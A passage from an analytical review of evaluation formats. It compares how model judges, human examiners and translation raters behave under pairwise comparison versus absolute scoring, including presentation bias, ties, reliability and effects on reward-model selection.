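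Another experiment used answers that were equal by design. Each of its 400 prompts combined a question with three formatting rules, such as using exactly three paragraphs or including certain keywords. GPT-4 wrote an answer that followed all the rules and then restyled it. The judges had to consider only the formatting rules and ignore length. In absolute scoring, the two versions got the same score in 85% to 93% of cases, depending on the judge, but the judges declared a tie in only 2% to 7% of pairwise comparisons. When they chose a winner, they tended to prefer the restyled answer.

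### Making a worse answer assertive

A preference between equally good answers may do little harm, so Tripathi and colleagues also tested pairs in which one answer was clearly worse. GPT-4 wrote one answer that followed all three formatting rules and others that broke one, two or three of them. The researchers made only the rule-breaking answers assertive and asked the two larger judges which answer was better.

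When neither answer was assertive, the judges identified the compliant answer in both formats, particularly when the other answer had broken more rules. When the rule-breaking answer was assertive, comparison became much less accurate, especially if that answer had broken only one or two rules. The accuracy of scoring barely changed. The paper plots these accuracies but doesn't give the numbers, so the drop is hard to quantify exactly.

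One of the printed examples suggests that the rewriting was imperfect. The prompt asked for a camera advertisement containing the word "innovative". The plain version of the answer meant to break two rules includes that word, but the assertive version replaces it with "revolutionary" and so breaks another rule. This should have made the compliant answer easier to pick, so it can't explain why comparison became less accurate.

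The researchers also tested whether assertive language could improve a model's place in a ranking. They ranked the six models that had written the MT-Bench answers by Elo rating, which is based on wins and losses, then made the answers of the three lowest-ranked models more assertive and repeated the judging. In the ranking based on comparisons, the lowest three were GPT-3.5, Alpaca-13B and LLaMA-13B, and they moved up considerably. In the ranking based on scores, the lowest three were GPT-3.5, LLaMA-13B and GPT-4, and their ratings changed less.

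GPT-4 was the most capable of the six models, so its place in the bottom three is strange. The ranking based on scores was harder to manipulate, but it seems to have been poor to begin with. If scores hardly distinguish good answers from bad ones, changing the tone may not affect them much either.

### Answers built to deceive

*The Comparative Trap* (Jeong, Park and colleagues, 2024) tested both formats on LLMBar-Adversarial, a set of 319 pairs in which one answer follows the instructions and the other doesn't but looks better. One prompt asks for an example that illustrates artificial intelligence. The better answer describes a robot vacuum cleaner, while the other lists uses in driving, medicine and finance. When GPT-3.5 compared the two and explained its choice, it preferred the list as "broader and more comprehensive", although the prompt asked for a single example.

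Absolute scoring was more accurate for all five judges that used both formats. But the paper gives two figures for Llama 3.1 8B's accuracy in comparisons, 48.6% in the main results and 61.4% in a later table. The higher figure equals the model's accuracy when scoring, so if it were correct, the format would have made no difference to this judge's accuracy. Liu, Shi and colleagues (2025), in *REIFE*, ran comparisons on the same pairs and got 50.9%, which supports the lower figure. Their results for the other judges also closely match those in the main table.

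| Judge | Scoring | Comparison | Comparison, rerun by Liu and colleagues |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-3.5 | 52.4% | 36.1% | 36.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B | 61.4% | 48.6% | 50.9% |
| GPT-4o-mini | 78.1% | 68.0% | 68.3% |
| GPT-4 | 82.8% | 77.7% | 79.3% |
| GPT-4o | 87.8% | 85.9% | 84.5% |

Absolute scoring was more accurate than pairwise comparison by 16 percentage points for GPT-3.5 but only 2 for GPT-4o, a difference of six pairs out of 319 that could easily be chance. GPT-3.5 was right in only 36% of comparisons, well below the 50% expected from guessing, which means it systematically favored the wrong answers rather than making random errors.

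To find out why comparison failed, Jeong and colleagues asked the judge to list each answer's strengths and weaknesses before choosing, and then read 100 explanations that led to a wrong choice. In 64 of them, the judge had correctly described what was wrong with the answer it then chose. In terms of the model described earlier, the judge detected the difference in correctness but gave more weight to presentation.

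This may overstate how well the judge understood the mistake. A model told to list weaknesses will find some in every answer, and may mention the decisive one without recognising its importance. Two of the paper's authors read the explanations and acknowledge that concentrating on the bad answer's weaknesses may have affected their reliability. In the main experiment, asking for explanations lowered the accuracy of comparison for four of the six judges tested.

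Comparison was more accurate than scoring on ordinary answers. Jeong and colleagues used 1,131 human judgments of MT-Bench answers and found that GPT-4o matched them 69.4% of the time when comparing and 52.3% when scoring. But these scores were whole numbers, so many pairs probably tied. To remove that disadvantage, the researchers used probability-weighted scores on 358 chat pairs from RewardBench, a collection of answer pairs for testing judges and reward models. Comparison was still more accurate, by 12 points for GPT-3.5, 7 for GPT-4, and 4 each for GPT-4o-mini and GPT-4o.

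These results don't necessarily mean that comparison is better at recognising substance. In ordinary pairs, the better answer is often also more polished, so a judge that favours polish will often be right. The human raters who supplied the labels may have favoured polish too. LLMBar has the opposite bias because its pairs were designed to fool model judges. If the design was based on what fooled judges that compare answers, the test would be especially hard for comparison.

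### Robustness or insensitivity

The main objection to the flip rates is that scores may be too coarse to register small differences. Suppose a judge's average score is 5.9 for a plain answer and 6.3 for its assertive version. Rounding turns both into 6, so the scores tie even though the judge slightly prefers the assertive version. The same rounding would hide a small difference in correctness. If rounding hid about three quarters of flips, it would reduce the flip rate from 35% to 9% without making the judge any less sensitive to tone.

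Tripathi and colleagues describe scoring answers with probability-weighted averages, which should almost never tie because they would have to agree to many decimal places. Yet they report ties, defined as identical scores, in 85% to 93% of pairs. They must have rounded the averages or used the single most likely score, but they state no rule for this. They also don't explain how they treated pairs that tied before any rewriting and so had no losing answer to rewrite. If they kept those pairs in the total, the flip rate for absolute scoring would look lower than it should.

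The unrounded averages could show whether the ties hide a bias. If the restyled answer had the higher average in most of the tied pairs, the judge favoured it in both formats. If it was higher in about half, scoring was neutral.

Accuracy provides a better test than flip rates or ties. Let $t$ be the share of pairs that tie and $a$ the accuracy on the rest. If a tie counts as half right, overall accuracy is

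$$A = (1-t)\,a + \tfrac{t}{2}.$$

Ties and random noise in the scores both move accuracy towards 50%, whether it starts above or below. So if scoring is merely a less sensitive version of comparison, its accuracy should be closer to 50%, provided ties replace right and wrong judgments at the same rate. If scoring's accuracy is further above 50% than comparison's, something else must have changed, such as the weight the judge gives to presentation.

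By this test, insensitivity could explain GPT-3.5's results on the deceptive pairs. Absolute scoring raised its accuracy from 36% to 52%, so it no longer favoured the wrong answers but was hardly better than guessing at picking the right ones. However, accuracy rose from 68% to 78% for GPT-4o-mini and from roughly chance to 61% for Llama 3.1 8B, and insensitivity can't explain either improvement. Jeong and colleagues used probability-weighted scores for these tests, so ties can't have affected the results much.

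The results on 100 ordinary LLMBar pairs also count against the objection. For each of the four GPT judges, pairwise comparison and absolute scoring were within 4 points of each other in accuracy, and scoring was right 81% to 96% of the time. If scoring missed differences of every kind, it would have done much worse.

The experiment with rule-breaking answers also partly addresses the objection. Scoring remained accurate when the worse answer became assertive, so the judge must have detected the broken rules. But formatting rules are easy to check in a single answer, as the distortion figures were for students who knew the range. The result provides little evidence about errors that a judge might notice only by seeing a conflicting answer.

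### What tied scores leave out

A model judge gives a probability to each possible score, so using only the most likely score can hide differences between texts. In an example from *Improving LLM-as-a-Judge Inference with the Judgment Distribution* (Wang, Zhang and Choi, 2025), two short stories tie because the most likely score for each is 5, but their probability-weighted average scores are 3.84 and 3.31.

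On RewardBench, with a scale from 1 to 9, the judge's most likely scores for the two answers tied in 17% of pairs for GPT-4o and 35% for Llama 3.1 8B. In those pairs, the average of the judge's score distribution favoured the right answer 72% of the time for GPT-4o and 69% for Llama. In the other pairs, the average and the most likely score were about equally accurate. Wang and colleagues also tried rounding the average to a whole number. This produced about as many ties as the most likely score did for GPT-4o and somewhat fewer for Llama, and the unrounded average favoured the right answer in about two thirds of them.

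On a 99-point scale, using the most likely score still produced many ties. GPT-4o's ties rose to 20%, while Llama's fell only to 24%. When the researchers rounded the averages instead, the finer scale reduced ties to 3% for GPT-4o and 7% for Llama. A judge's printed score may therefore omit useful information, and a finer scale doesn't guarantee that the judge will use the extra numbers.

Landesberg (2026), in *When LLM Judge Scores Look Good but Best-of-N Decisions Fail*, found the same problem with GPT-5. In best-of-N selection, a system generates several answers to a prompt and a judge picks one. GPT-5 could score answers from 0 to 100 but used only about 20 values. Landesberg tested both formats on 7,000 pairs whose quality scores came with the dataset.

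| | Scoring | Comparison |
|---|---|---|
| Pairs that tied | 59.8% | 3.9% |
| Agreement with the reference, ties excluded | 75.2% | 81.1% |
| Agreement with the reference, a tie counting half | 60.5% | 80.6% |
| Gain over random choice, as a share of the possible gain | 21.1% | 61.2% |

Ties account for most of the difference. The formula above gives an accuracy of about 60% for scoring, close to the reported 60.5%. In 3,662 of the tied pairs, one answer had a higher reference score. When GPT-5 compared the answers in those pairs directly, it picked a winner in 97.9% of them and was right 78.5% of the time, so it could often recognise differences that its scores did not show.

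These results favour comparison but don't show whether it gives presentation more weight. Landesberg planted no features, and the reference scores may themselves reward style. The 7,000 pairs include 500 easy ones in which one answer was deliberately unhelpful, and these raised the overall results. Landesberg also tested choosing the best of four answers, comparing every pair and tracking the tokens used. Comparison did worse than scoring on this task, both with GPT-4.1-mini and in a small trial with GPT-5.

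Landesberg also tried adjusting the scores for answer length, which broke many of the ties, but not reliably in favor of the better answer. Across five judges, the gain from selection rose by an average of 2.6 points, while agreement with the reference on which answer was better fell by an average of 3.7 points.

Fewer ties aren't always an improvement, because some pairs are equal. Yagubyan's judges usually chose a winner even though the average scores of the two answers differed by only 0.19 and 0.36 points on a 10-point scale. Yagubyan argues that comparison exaggerates negligible differences. But the scores were also noisy, with 44.7% of their variance coming from repeated judgments of the same answer. Without an independent standard of quality, the study can't show whether the winners were arbitrary or the scores missed real differences.

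### Preferences that scores hide

A study of recorded speech shows more directly how scores can hide a preference. Huo, Mehta and colleagues (2026), in *Louder, Longer, Livelier*, tested six models that judge speech quality, using recordings that differed in one controlled respect. When only the volume differed, all five judges that could compare recordings favoured the version that was 6 decibels louder, which won 54% to 62% of the time, counting a tie as half a win.

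Loudness affected the scores less consistently. One judge gave the louder recordings slightly higher scores. Another preferred the louder version in comparisons but gave both versions identical scores. For the two Gemini models, the difference in scores between versions was not statistically significant. Adding a second of silence at each end of a recording hardly changed one judge's scores, but the padded recording won only 6.9% of that judge's comparisons.

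Identical scores therefore don't prove that a judge is indifferent. The judge may have a preference that the scoring scale is too coarse to record, or the preference may arise only when the judge sees both options. Either way, scoring is attractive to someone who wants labels that volume doesn't affect. But the experiment included no pairs in which one recording was known to be better, so it can't show whether scores would also fail to reflect a real difference in quality.

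Scoring does not always protect against irrelevant features either. Four of the five judges that gave scores rated speech differently depending on the speaker's emotion. In comparisons, the judges' explanations rarely mentioned the feature that had changed their verdict. By contrast, GPT-3.5 often mentioned the decisive flaw in the deceptive LLMBar pairs. This difference is understandable, since Jeong and colleagues looked for an error the judge should have noticed, while Huo and colleagues looked for the reason it had been swayed.

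### Answers with verifiable errors

The best test of whether a format tracks correctness uses answers that are objectively right or wrong. The Reasoning part of RewardBench comes close, because it pairs correct solutions to mathematics and programming problems with faulty ones. Wang and colleagues tested four judges in three formats, including side-by-side scoring, on this part and on Chat Hard, another part of RewardBench that consists mostly of LLMBar pairs. They ran each judge with and without an explanation before its verdict. The table shows the better of the two results, using averages of the judge's probabilities.

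| Judge and test | Separate scores | Side-by-side scores | Comparison |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o, Reasoning | 88.0% | 92.4% | 93.6% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Reasoning | 81.9% | 87.6% | 78.3% |
| Mistral 7B, Reasoning | 77.5% | 80.2% | 63.8% |
| Prometheus 2 7B, Reasoning | 77.6% | 75.1% | 69.8% |
| GPT-4o, Chat Hard | 79.8% | 70.8% | 79.4% |
| Llama 3.1 8B, Chat Hard | 58.8% | 45.0% | 50.0% |
| Mistral 7B, Chat Hard | 53.5% | 41.2% | 39.3% |
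| Prometheus 2 7B, Chat Hard | 54.4% | 43.0% | 50.7% |

GPT-4o was about 6 points more accurate on Reasoning when it compared solutions than when it scored them separately, but the three weaker judges did better with separate scores. Wang and colleagues suggest that only a more capable judge can make good use of the second answer. This complicates the evaluability hypothesis, under which a second answer should help most when a rater can't judge the first. The weaker models presumably needed the most help, but they were less accurate when they compared answers.

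On Reasoning, seeing the second solution while scoring helped three of the four judges by 3 to 6 points. On Chat Hard, it hurt all four by 9 to 14 points. The judges gave scores in both tests, so having to choose between the solutions can't explain these changes.

This pattern fits the earlier argument that a second answer can reveal an error but can also make presentation more influential. Two solutions to a mathematics problem may disagree on a step or result, which the judge can then check. In LLMBar pairs, the more obvious difference may be that one answer looks fuller or more polished.

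Liu and colleagues give an instruction-following example in which pairwise comparison could either help or mislead a judge. The task is to find the most common word in a sentence. One answer says, in a complete sentence, that the word is "humans" and that it appears twice. The other just lists "from", "a" and "perspective". The list is correct, because each of its words appears twice and "humans" appears only once. A judge that counts the words will benefit from seeing that the answers conflict, but one that doesn't count them may prefer the wrong answer because it is a complete sentence.

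The effect of choosing is less clear. On Reasoning, the weaker judges did much worse when they chose between two solutions than when they scored them side by side. On Chat Hard, GPT-4o was nearly 9 points more accurate when it chose than when it scored side by side, and was as accurate as when it scored the responses separately. These differences could also depend on details of the prompts.

Asking Llama for an explanation before its verdict raised its accuracy on Reasoning from 64.6% to 78.3% in comparisons but lowered it from 81.9% to 70.2% with separate scores. Wang and colleagues attribute the drop to a loss of information, because the model becomes more committed to one score after writing an explanation. Comparing the formats with only one kind of prompt can therefore give a misleading result.

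Presentation can matter even when errors are verifiable. In RewardBench's mathematics pairs, people wrote the correct solutions and a model wrote the faulty ones, so the solutions can differ in style as well as correctness. Tripathi and colleagues varied the style of the worse answer separately in their experiment with formatting rules, but they didn't test mathematics, code or factual claims.

All the judges in the tests with verifiable errors date from 2024 or earlier. The advantage of absolute scoring on deceptive answers nearly disappeared as judges improved from GPT-3.5 to GPT-4o, which suggests that it may be small for current models on pairs about as difficult as those tested. The advantage could return on harder questions, where even a strong judge can't find the error. The legal study by Yang and colleagues used newer judges, but the better answers were almost always longer, so its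 results don't show whether presentation sways these judges.

### What carries over to people

The flip rates of 35% and 9% don't carry over to human raters, because they depend on the judges, the scale and the unexplained treatment of ties. People can also look up a fact or run a program, which the judges in these experiments couldn't do. But a person with two minutes may skip most of a long document that a model would process in full.

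Pairwise comparison has an advantage over absolute scoring when different people score the answers, because some raters are more lenient than others. It lacks this advantage with a model judge that scores both answers using the same prompt, which is like a single rater whose leniency stays the same. A format that works less well for models could therefore still be better for a large group of human raters.

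On the other hand, scoring may protect people less than the model experiments suggest, because someone who scores both answers can remember the first.

Researchers can average a model's possible scores, weighted by their probabilities, but a person usually gives only one number. Researchers could average many people's scores instead, but this costs more. People also produce many ties on a short scale, as crowdworkers did in the study by Bansal and colleagues.

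People and models are not always influenced by the same features. Huo and colleagues asked 15 listeners to compare some of the recordings. They favoured the louder version 61% of the time, much like the judges. But when one recording expressed the same meaning in richer language, the judges favoured it 71% of the time and the listeners only 55%, which is too close to 50% to establish a preference. The judges slightly favoured happy over neutral speech, at 53%, but the listeners chose it only 41% of the time. The listeners didn't score recordings separately, so these results can't show which format would have influenced them more.

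## Evidence from essay marking and translation evaluation

Examination boards and translation researchers were comparing pairwise comparison with absolute scoring long before people needed labels for AI answers. Education researchers call pairwise comparison "comparative judgement". A teacher or examiner reads two pieces of work and picks the better one, usually without a rubric, and a statistical model turns many of these choices into a score for each piece.

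### From choices to marks

researchED's *Comparative judgement* (2018), by the director of education at a company that provides the method, describes the judgments as quick and holistic, and traces the algorithm to Thurstone. Researchers now often use the closely related Bradley-Terry model, the basis of the pairwise loss for reward models. It places essays on a scale whose unit is the logit. An essay that is one logit better wins 73% of the time, and one that is two logits better wins 88% of the time. Judges don't have to compare every essay with every other, because the model can place A and B relative to each other if judges have compared both with C.

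The usual measure of success is reliability, the share of the variation in the final scores that isn't measurement error. In *Using adaptive comparative judgement to obtain a highly reliable rank order*, Whitehouse and Pollitt (2012) had 23 teachers and examiners compare 564 geography essays and reported a reliability of 0.97. Their software used the results so far to pair essays of similar quality. This pairing makes each judgment more informative, but it can also inflate the reliability figure, because chance results early on influence which essays judges compare later.

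In *Evaluating Comparative Judgment as an Approach to Essay Scoring*, Steedle and Ferrara (2016) found that comparative judgment reached a reliability above 0.80 with about nine judgments per essay on two essay prompts. The results agreed with rubric scores about as well as two professional scorers would be expected to agree with each other. They also correlated slightly better than rubric scores did with a multiple-choice writing test. Handwriting and padding can't affect multiple-choice scores, so this correlation is useful evidence, although students who do well on the test may also write longer essays.

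A comparison took 94 seconds on average and a rubric score 119, but comparison took more time per essay because each essay was judged nine times. If each comparison counts towards both essays, that is about seven minutes of judging time per essay, compared with two minutes for a single rubric score.

### Marking and comparing the same work

In *How accurate are examiners' judgments of script quality?* (Gill and Bramley, 2008), five history examiners and five physics examiners each looked at 90 pairs of scripts (students' completed exam papers) with the marks removed. For each pair, they graded both scripts, said which was better overall, and rated their confidence. Gill and Bramley counted a judgment as correct when it agreed with the original marking. In both subjects, examiners were more accurate and more confident when comparing scripts than when grading them.

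The two accuracy figures aren't directly comparable, however. A guess is right half the time in a comparison but less often when there are several grades to choose from. Most scripts were also near a grade boundary, where a small disagreement changes the grade, while the scripts in some pairs were as much as 16 marks apart. Turning the grades into preferences would have made a fairer test. Unlike in most other studies, examiners had both scripts in front of them when they graded, so the presence of a second script can't account for the difference.

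*Is comparative judgement just a quick form of multiple marking?* by Benton and Gallacher comes closer to explaining any advantage of comparison. They used 150 English essays of about 500 words, written for the GCSE, an exam that students in England take at about 16. Examiners had compared the essays and also marked them several times. Benton and Gallacher checked how well each set of results predicted the same students' achievement on other assessments. Marks predicted achievement better when several markers contributed and when a statistical model adjusted their scores. The researchers conclude that any advantage of comparison comes from the number of judgments and the model that combines them. This fits the earlier worked example, in which comparison's advantage came from cancelling leniency.

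*Multiple marking methods as alternatives to single marker analytical essay marking* (Walland and Benton, 2026) later tested whether quick scores could provide the same benefit. The study used three sets of 150 GCSE English essays with matching distributions of marks. Examiners compared one set in pairs, ranked another in packs of ten, and scored the third on a simplified scheme, with 0 to 6 for content and organisation and 0 to 4 for technical accuracy. The researchers correlated each set of results with the students' marks on a similar essay in another exam.

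| Method | Judgments per essay | Reliability | Correlation with the other essay | Hours per 1,000 essays |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| One detailed mark | 1 | not measured | 0.60 to 0.64 | 149 |
| Simplified scores | 3 | 0.84 | 0.71 | 157 |
| Pairwise comparison | 10 | 0.75 | 0.71 | 304 |
| Pairwise comparison | about 19 | 0.87 | 0.74 | 568 |
| Ranking packs of ten | 7.5 packs | 0.92 | 0.64 | 381 |

Three simplified scores did as well as ten comparisons and took about half the time. The differences in correlation between the three new methods were not statistically significant, and the reliability figures for scores and comparisons are not strictly comparable. But the results show no advantage for comparison over absolute scoring once several people score each essay.

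Shared bias may also have raised these correlations. The same student wrote both essays, so if both essays' examiners liked neat handwriting, their marks would correlate more strongly without either judgment being better.

### Handwriting, spelling and blank answers

Chambers and Cunningham (2022), in *Exploring the Validity of Comparative Judgement*, tested whether comparison rewards irrelevant features. They used a 60-mark GCSE physical education paper that gives no marks for spelling or grammar, and chose ten scripts for each of four features. For three features, volunteers copied each script twice in their own handwriting, once faithfully and once with a single type of change. They removed crossings-out and stray insertions, corrected the language, or replaced some wrong answers with blanks. For the fourth, they rewrote hard-to-read scripts in clearer handwriting.

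Ten experienced examiners ranked packs of four scripts from best to worst. None saw both versions of a script or knew about the changes. The table converts the effects into exam marks at the researchers' rate of 5 marks per logit and gives 95% intervals calculated from their standard errors.

| Change | Average effect in marks | 95% interval |
|---|---|---|
| Neater appearance | +1.0 | −6.4 to +8.3 |
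| Clearer handwriting | +4.7 | −0.1 to +9.4 |
| Better spelling, punctuation and grammar | +1.3 | −2.3 to +4.8 |
| Blanks in place of wrong answers | −5.2 | −9.6 to −0.8 |

Chambers and Cunningham conclude that appearance and language did not seem to affect the judges. The data on appearance are too imprecise to support this, since they are compatible with an effect of 8 marks in favour of neat scripts. The evidence for their conclusion about language is somewhat better.

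The handwriting effect, which was just short of statistical significance, probably has two causes. The first is that bad handwriting can hide a correct answer from a judge. One examiner said of an answer, "I can't read that. I think it might say hamstrings." The second is that judges can react to neatness itself. Another examiner admitted to being put off by some students' writing and well disposed towards neat writing. The researchers had selected scripts that were hard to read, so the effect may be smaller for typical ones.

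The two formats differ most clearly in how examiners treat blank answers. A wrong answer and a blank both get zero under the mark scheme, so an examiner who marks question by question cannot treat them differently. Examiners who ranked whole scripts did treat them differently, by about 5 marks out of 60. With only ten scripts and four features tested, this result could be due to chance, but an earlier experiment had the same result.

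Bramley (2012) reported that experiment in *The effect of manipulating features of examinees' scripts on their perceived quality*. Six senior examiners ranked chemistry scripts, again in packs of four, and each saw both versions of all 40 scripts in separate rounds. Scripts with wrong answers ranked higher than scripts with blanks by the equivalent of 2.1 marks, although their totals were the same. Scripts with better written English ranked higher by the equivalent of 1.1 marks (p = 0.061). Chambers and Cunningham count this as further evidence that spelling and grammar don't matter, but the estimated effect was about one mark in the same direction in both experiments, so a small effect remains quite possible.

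Bramley also changed which questions a student had answered correctly while keeping the total mark the same. Examiners preferred scripts with more of their marks from questions testing "good chemistry", by 1.6 marks, and scripts from students who did unexpectedly well on hard questions and badly on easy ones, by 1.4 marks. These preferences are not superficial, because an examiner may reasonably think that a hard question reveals more about a student than an easy one, even if the mark scheme only adds up the points.

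A preference for wrong answers over blanks is less obviously reasonable. A wrong answer can show partial knowledge, but these answers had earned no marks under the mark scheme. Filling the blanks also makes a script look fuller, so the effect may be partly due to length, which neither experiment varied separately. Raters with the same preference would favour an AI assistant that guesses over one that admits it doesn't know.

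Asking judges what influences them is a poor way to detect such effects. Two of Bramley's six examiners said that blanks gave a worse impression than wrong answers, and two said the opposite. According to *How do judges in comparative judgement exercises make their judgements?*, judges in earlier trials used missing answers to tell scripts apart but seldom mentioned superficial features. They may not have noticed that those features influenced them, or may not have wanted to admit it. A choice between two scripts also leaves no record of how the judge reached it, whereas scoring each question shows where a script gained or lost marks.

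### Does ordinary marking avoid these effects?

Handwriting can affect absolute scores. *Legibility and the rating of second language writing* reviews experiments in which raters scored the same essays in good handwriting, in bad handwriting and sometimes in type. In all but one, the more legible version got higher scores. However, Chambers and Cunningham cite two studies of British examination boards, from 1983 and 1998, that found no effect of handwriting on grades. Those boards had highly trained examiners and detailed mark schemes, which may explain the difference. Chambers and Cunningham also mention research by Suto and Novaković, who found that handwriting had no great influence on any of three ways of judging scripts, two of which were paired comparison and ranking.

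No experiment described here had examiners both mark and compare the altered scripts, so the size of the difference between the formats is unknown except for blank answers. Even for blanks, comparison may not be the cause, because examiners in the comparison studies judged whole scripts, whereas ordinary marking goes question by question. One of Chambers and Cunningham's examiners remarked that prejudice about handwriting was less obvious when marking everyone's answers to question one, then to question two. An examiner who gave each script a single overall grade might penalise blanks just as much as one who compared scripts.

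The same confusion affects the lawyers' results in *JudgmentBench*, where the rubric items limited which qualities could earn points. In both fields, breaking a judgment into parts seems to limit the influence of a general impression, but also to ignore merits that the parts don't cover.

### Why high reliability is not enough

Bramley's scale had a reliability of 0.98 and a correlation of 0.95 with the original marks, yet judges still penalised blanks. Neither figure is designed to detect that kind of bias. Suppose the final scores combine the intended quality with a presentation feature that all judges like, plus noise. If quality and presentation are unrelated and have variances $V_q$ and $V_f$ in the scores, and the noise that remains after averaging has variance $V_e$, then

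$$\text{reliability} = \frac{V_q + V_f}{V_q + V_f + V_e}, \qquad \text{correlation with quality} = \sqrt{\frac{V_q}{V_q + V_f + V_e}}.$$

A bias that raters share raises reliability, the usual check on a scale, while lowering the scores' correlation with quality. With quality variance $V_q = 1$, error variance $V_e = 0.1$ and no presentation effect, reliability is 0.91 and the correlation with quality is 0.95. If presentation affects scores as much as quality does ($V_f = 1$), reliability rises to 0.95 and the correlation falls to 0.69. In Walland and Benton's study, the ranking method had the highest reliability and a correlation of only 0.64 with scores on the other essay, although that set of essays also had the lowest correlation under ordinary marking.

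A high correlation with marks is more reassuring, but markers may share the judges' biases. The correlation can also be high despite an effect that matters for close decisions. Bramley's scripts ranged from 11 to 50 marks, and a shift of 2 marks hardly affects a correlation over that range, but it can reverse the order of two scripts one mark apart. Pairs of AI answers are often close in quality, so a small shift could reverse their order too.

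Thwaites and colleagues (2025) find that the evidence for using comparative judgement to assess second-language writing consists largely of correlations with rubric scores. They find little evidence on whether judges attend to the right qualities.

### Why translation evaluation moved from ranking to scores

Unlike the educators who advocate comparison, machine translation researchers have moved away from it. Their main annual contest, run by the Conference on Machine Translation (WMT), based its official results on relative ranking until 2016. Annotators typically saw five systems' translations of a sentence, along with the source and a human reference translation, and ranked the five. Each ranking supplied ten pairwise comparisons.

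Annotators often disagreed about how to rank the systems. A ranking also doesn't show whether the best system is good, or whether this year's systems are better than last year's. Another drawback is that the number of possible pairs grows roughly with the square of the number of systems, from 10 pairs for 5 systems to 190 for 20.

Graham and colleagues had proposed an alternative in 2013, in *Continuous Measurement Scales in Human Evaluation of Machine Translation*. In the form that WMT adopted, called direct assessment, a rater sees one translation and moves a slider from 0 to 100 to show how well it expresses the meaning of the reference. To remove differences in leniency and in use of the scale, researchers standardise each score $s_{ij}$ using that rater's own mean $m_i$ and standard deviation $d_i$:

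$$z_{ij} = \frac{s_{ij} - m_i}{d_i}.$$

Researchers using direct assessment include some translations that they have deliberately damaged, and exclude raters who don't reliably score these lower than the undamaged versions. Graham and colleagues found that these checks made crowdworkers more consistent with themselves, and that standardising the scores improved agreement between workers. WMT tried direct assessment alongside ranking in 2016 and made it the official method in 2017.

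The improvement doesn't show that scoring one translation at a time makes raters less sensitive to presentation, because it came from a package of changes that included filtering raters, and the measure was again consistency. The damaged translations check attention well, but they are a weak test of accuracy. Damage usually makes a sentence less fluent, so a rater who rewards fluency and ignores meaning could pass.

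### Expert error annotation

Freitag and colleagues (2021) tested how far such ratings could be trusted in *Experts, Errors, and Context*. Professional translators reassessed leading English-to-German and Chinese-to-English systems from the 2020 contest, along with human translations. They used MQM, the method of marking and weighting errors introduced in the first section, and could see the source text and the surrounding document. They rated the human translations clearly above the machine ones, a gap that WMT's own ratings had largely missed, and ranked the machine systems in a different order.

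Both methods were forms of absolute scoring, so the reordering is not evidence for or against pairwise comparison. It does show how much results can change within one format when the raters, instructions and available context change. Freitag and colleagues also had professionals give each segment a simple score from 0 to 6. Those scores agreed with the error annotation better than WMT's ratings did, which suggests that the improvement came partly from the professionals' knowledge and not only from listing errors.

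Song and colleagues more recently tested a side-by-side version of MQM. Annotators agreed with one another more than when they saw one translation at a time, treated the same error more consistently when it occurred in both translations, and noticed subtle errors that they otherwise missed. The ranking of systems stayed stable. In this case, seeing a second translation made raters more careful about substance, as the evaluability hypothesis predicts. But these annotators had to point to each error and could check it against the source, while someone who only has to pick a winner can skip both steps.

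### Judges who know the subject

Whitehouse and Pollitt present evidence that judges need to teach at the level they are judging. Chambers and Cunningham describe a study by Davies and colleagues in which mathematicians and educated non-mathematicians compared written explanations of mathematical proof. The non-mathematicians' choices did not produce a reliable scale and correlated only modestly with the mathematicians', so comparing the texts did not make up for their lack of mathematical knowledge.

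In other studies, non-experts have produced results that correlate with those of experts. Critics of comparative judgement consider this a problem because it raises doubts about what the experts contribute. The non-experts may recognise real quality, or both groups may respond to an obvious feature, such as length, that happens to correlate with quality in that set of work. In their reply, researchers at Loughborough University largely agree that expert judgement alone is a weak foundation for the method, and that the method's validity has to be tested empirically.

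When rating translations, access to the source matters as much as expertise. Suppose one translation says a contract ends in March and another says May. A reader who doesn't know the source language can see the conflict but not which is right, and may choose the smoother sentence. A translator with the source can simply check the month. Raters who have nothing to check the translations against may therefore not get the benefit that Song and colleagues found from showing two translations.

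## Effects on trained models and public leaderboards

A bias in raters' labels can become weaker or stronger in the trained model. Training a reward model on thousands of judgments averages out noise but not a preference that the raters share. The developer then uses the reward model to search for high-scoring answers, and this search can turn a mild preference into a strong one.

Suppose a system writes 64 answers to each prompt and a reward model picks the one with the highest reward. Quality and a presentation feature vary independently among the answers, each with a standard deviation of 1, and the reward is quality plus $b$ times the feature. The highest of 64 draws from a normal curve lies on average about 2.34 standard deviations above the mean. Compared with a random answer, the chosen one therefore gains

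$$\text{quality: } \frac{2.34}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}, \qquad \text{presentation: } \frac{2.34\,b}{\sqrt{1+b^2}}.$$

If one label format leads to $b = 0.2$ and the other to $b = 0.5$, the gain in presentation rises from 0.46 to 1.05 standard deviations, while the gain in quality falls only from 2.3 to 2.1. A test of overall quality could easily miss this difference, even if a word count would reveal it.

### Selecting answers with scores or choices

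Bansal and colleagues, who found that scores and choices for the same answers often conflicted, also trained a reward model on each kind of label. GPT-3.5-Turbo gave about 24,600 separate scores and 46,500 pairwise choices for answers by Alpaca-7B. Nearly half the choices were ties, which the pairwise loss can't use, so the two training sets were roughly the same size.

For each of 553 new instructions, Alpaca generated 64 answers and each reward model selected the one it scored highest. People then judged the selected answers against answers from DaVinci-003, an OpenAI model. Some chose between the two answers, and others scored answers from 1 to 7, with the higher score counting as a win and a tie as half a win.

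| How the answer was selected | Win rate by human choices | Gain by human choices | Gain by human scores |
|---|---|---|---|
| At random | 33.9% | | |
| Reward model trained on scores | 39.2% | 5.3 points | 5.0 points |
| Reward model trained on choices | 45.1% | 11.2 points | 4.3 points |

The choice-trained reward model was well ahead when people chose between answers, but had no advantage when they scored them. This may be partly because scores tie more often, which makes gains look smaller. But ties can't easily reverse a ranking unless one set of answers ties much more often than the other.

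The human results are also fairly imprecise, because with 553 instructions each win rate has a standard error of about 2 points. The shift from a lead of 5.9 points to a deficit of 0.7 has a standard error of up to about 4 points, so it could be due to chance.

The pattern was clearer when Bansal and colleagues used GPT-3.5-Turbo as the judge and smaller reward models based on RoBERTa. When GPT-3.5-Turbo chose between answers, those selected by the choice-trained reward model won 47.3% of the time and those selected by the score-trained model won 43.9%. When it scored the answers instead, the order reversed, with 42.0% for the choice-trained model and 47.7% for the score-trained one. But GPT-3.5-Turbo had also supplied the training labels, so each reward model had been trained to reproduce one of the two kinds of judgment later used to test it.

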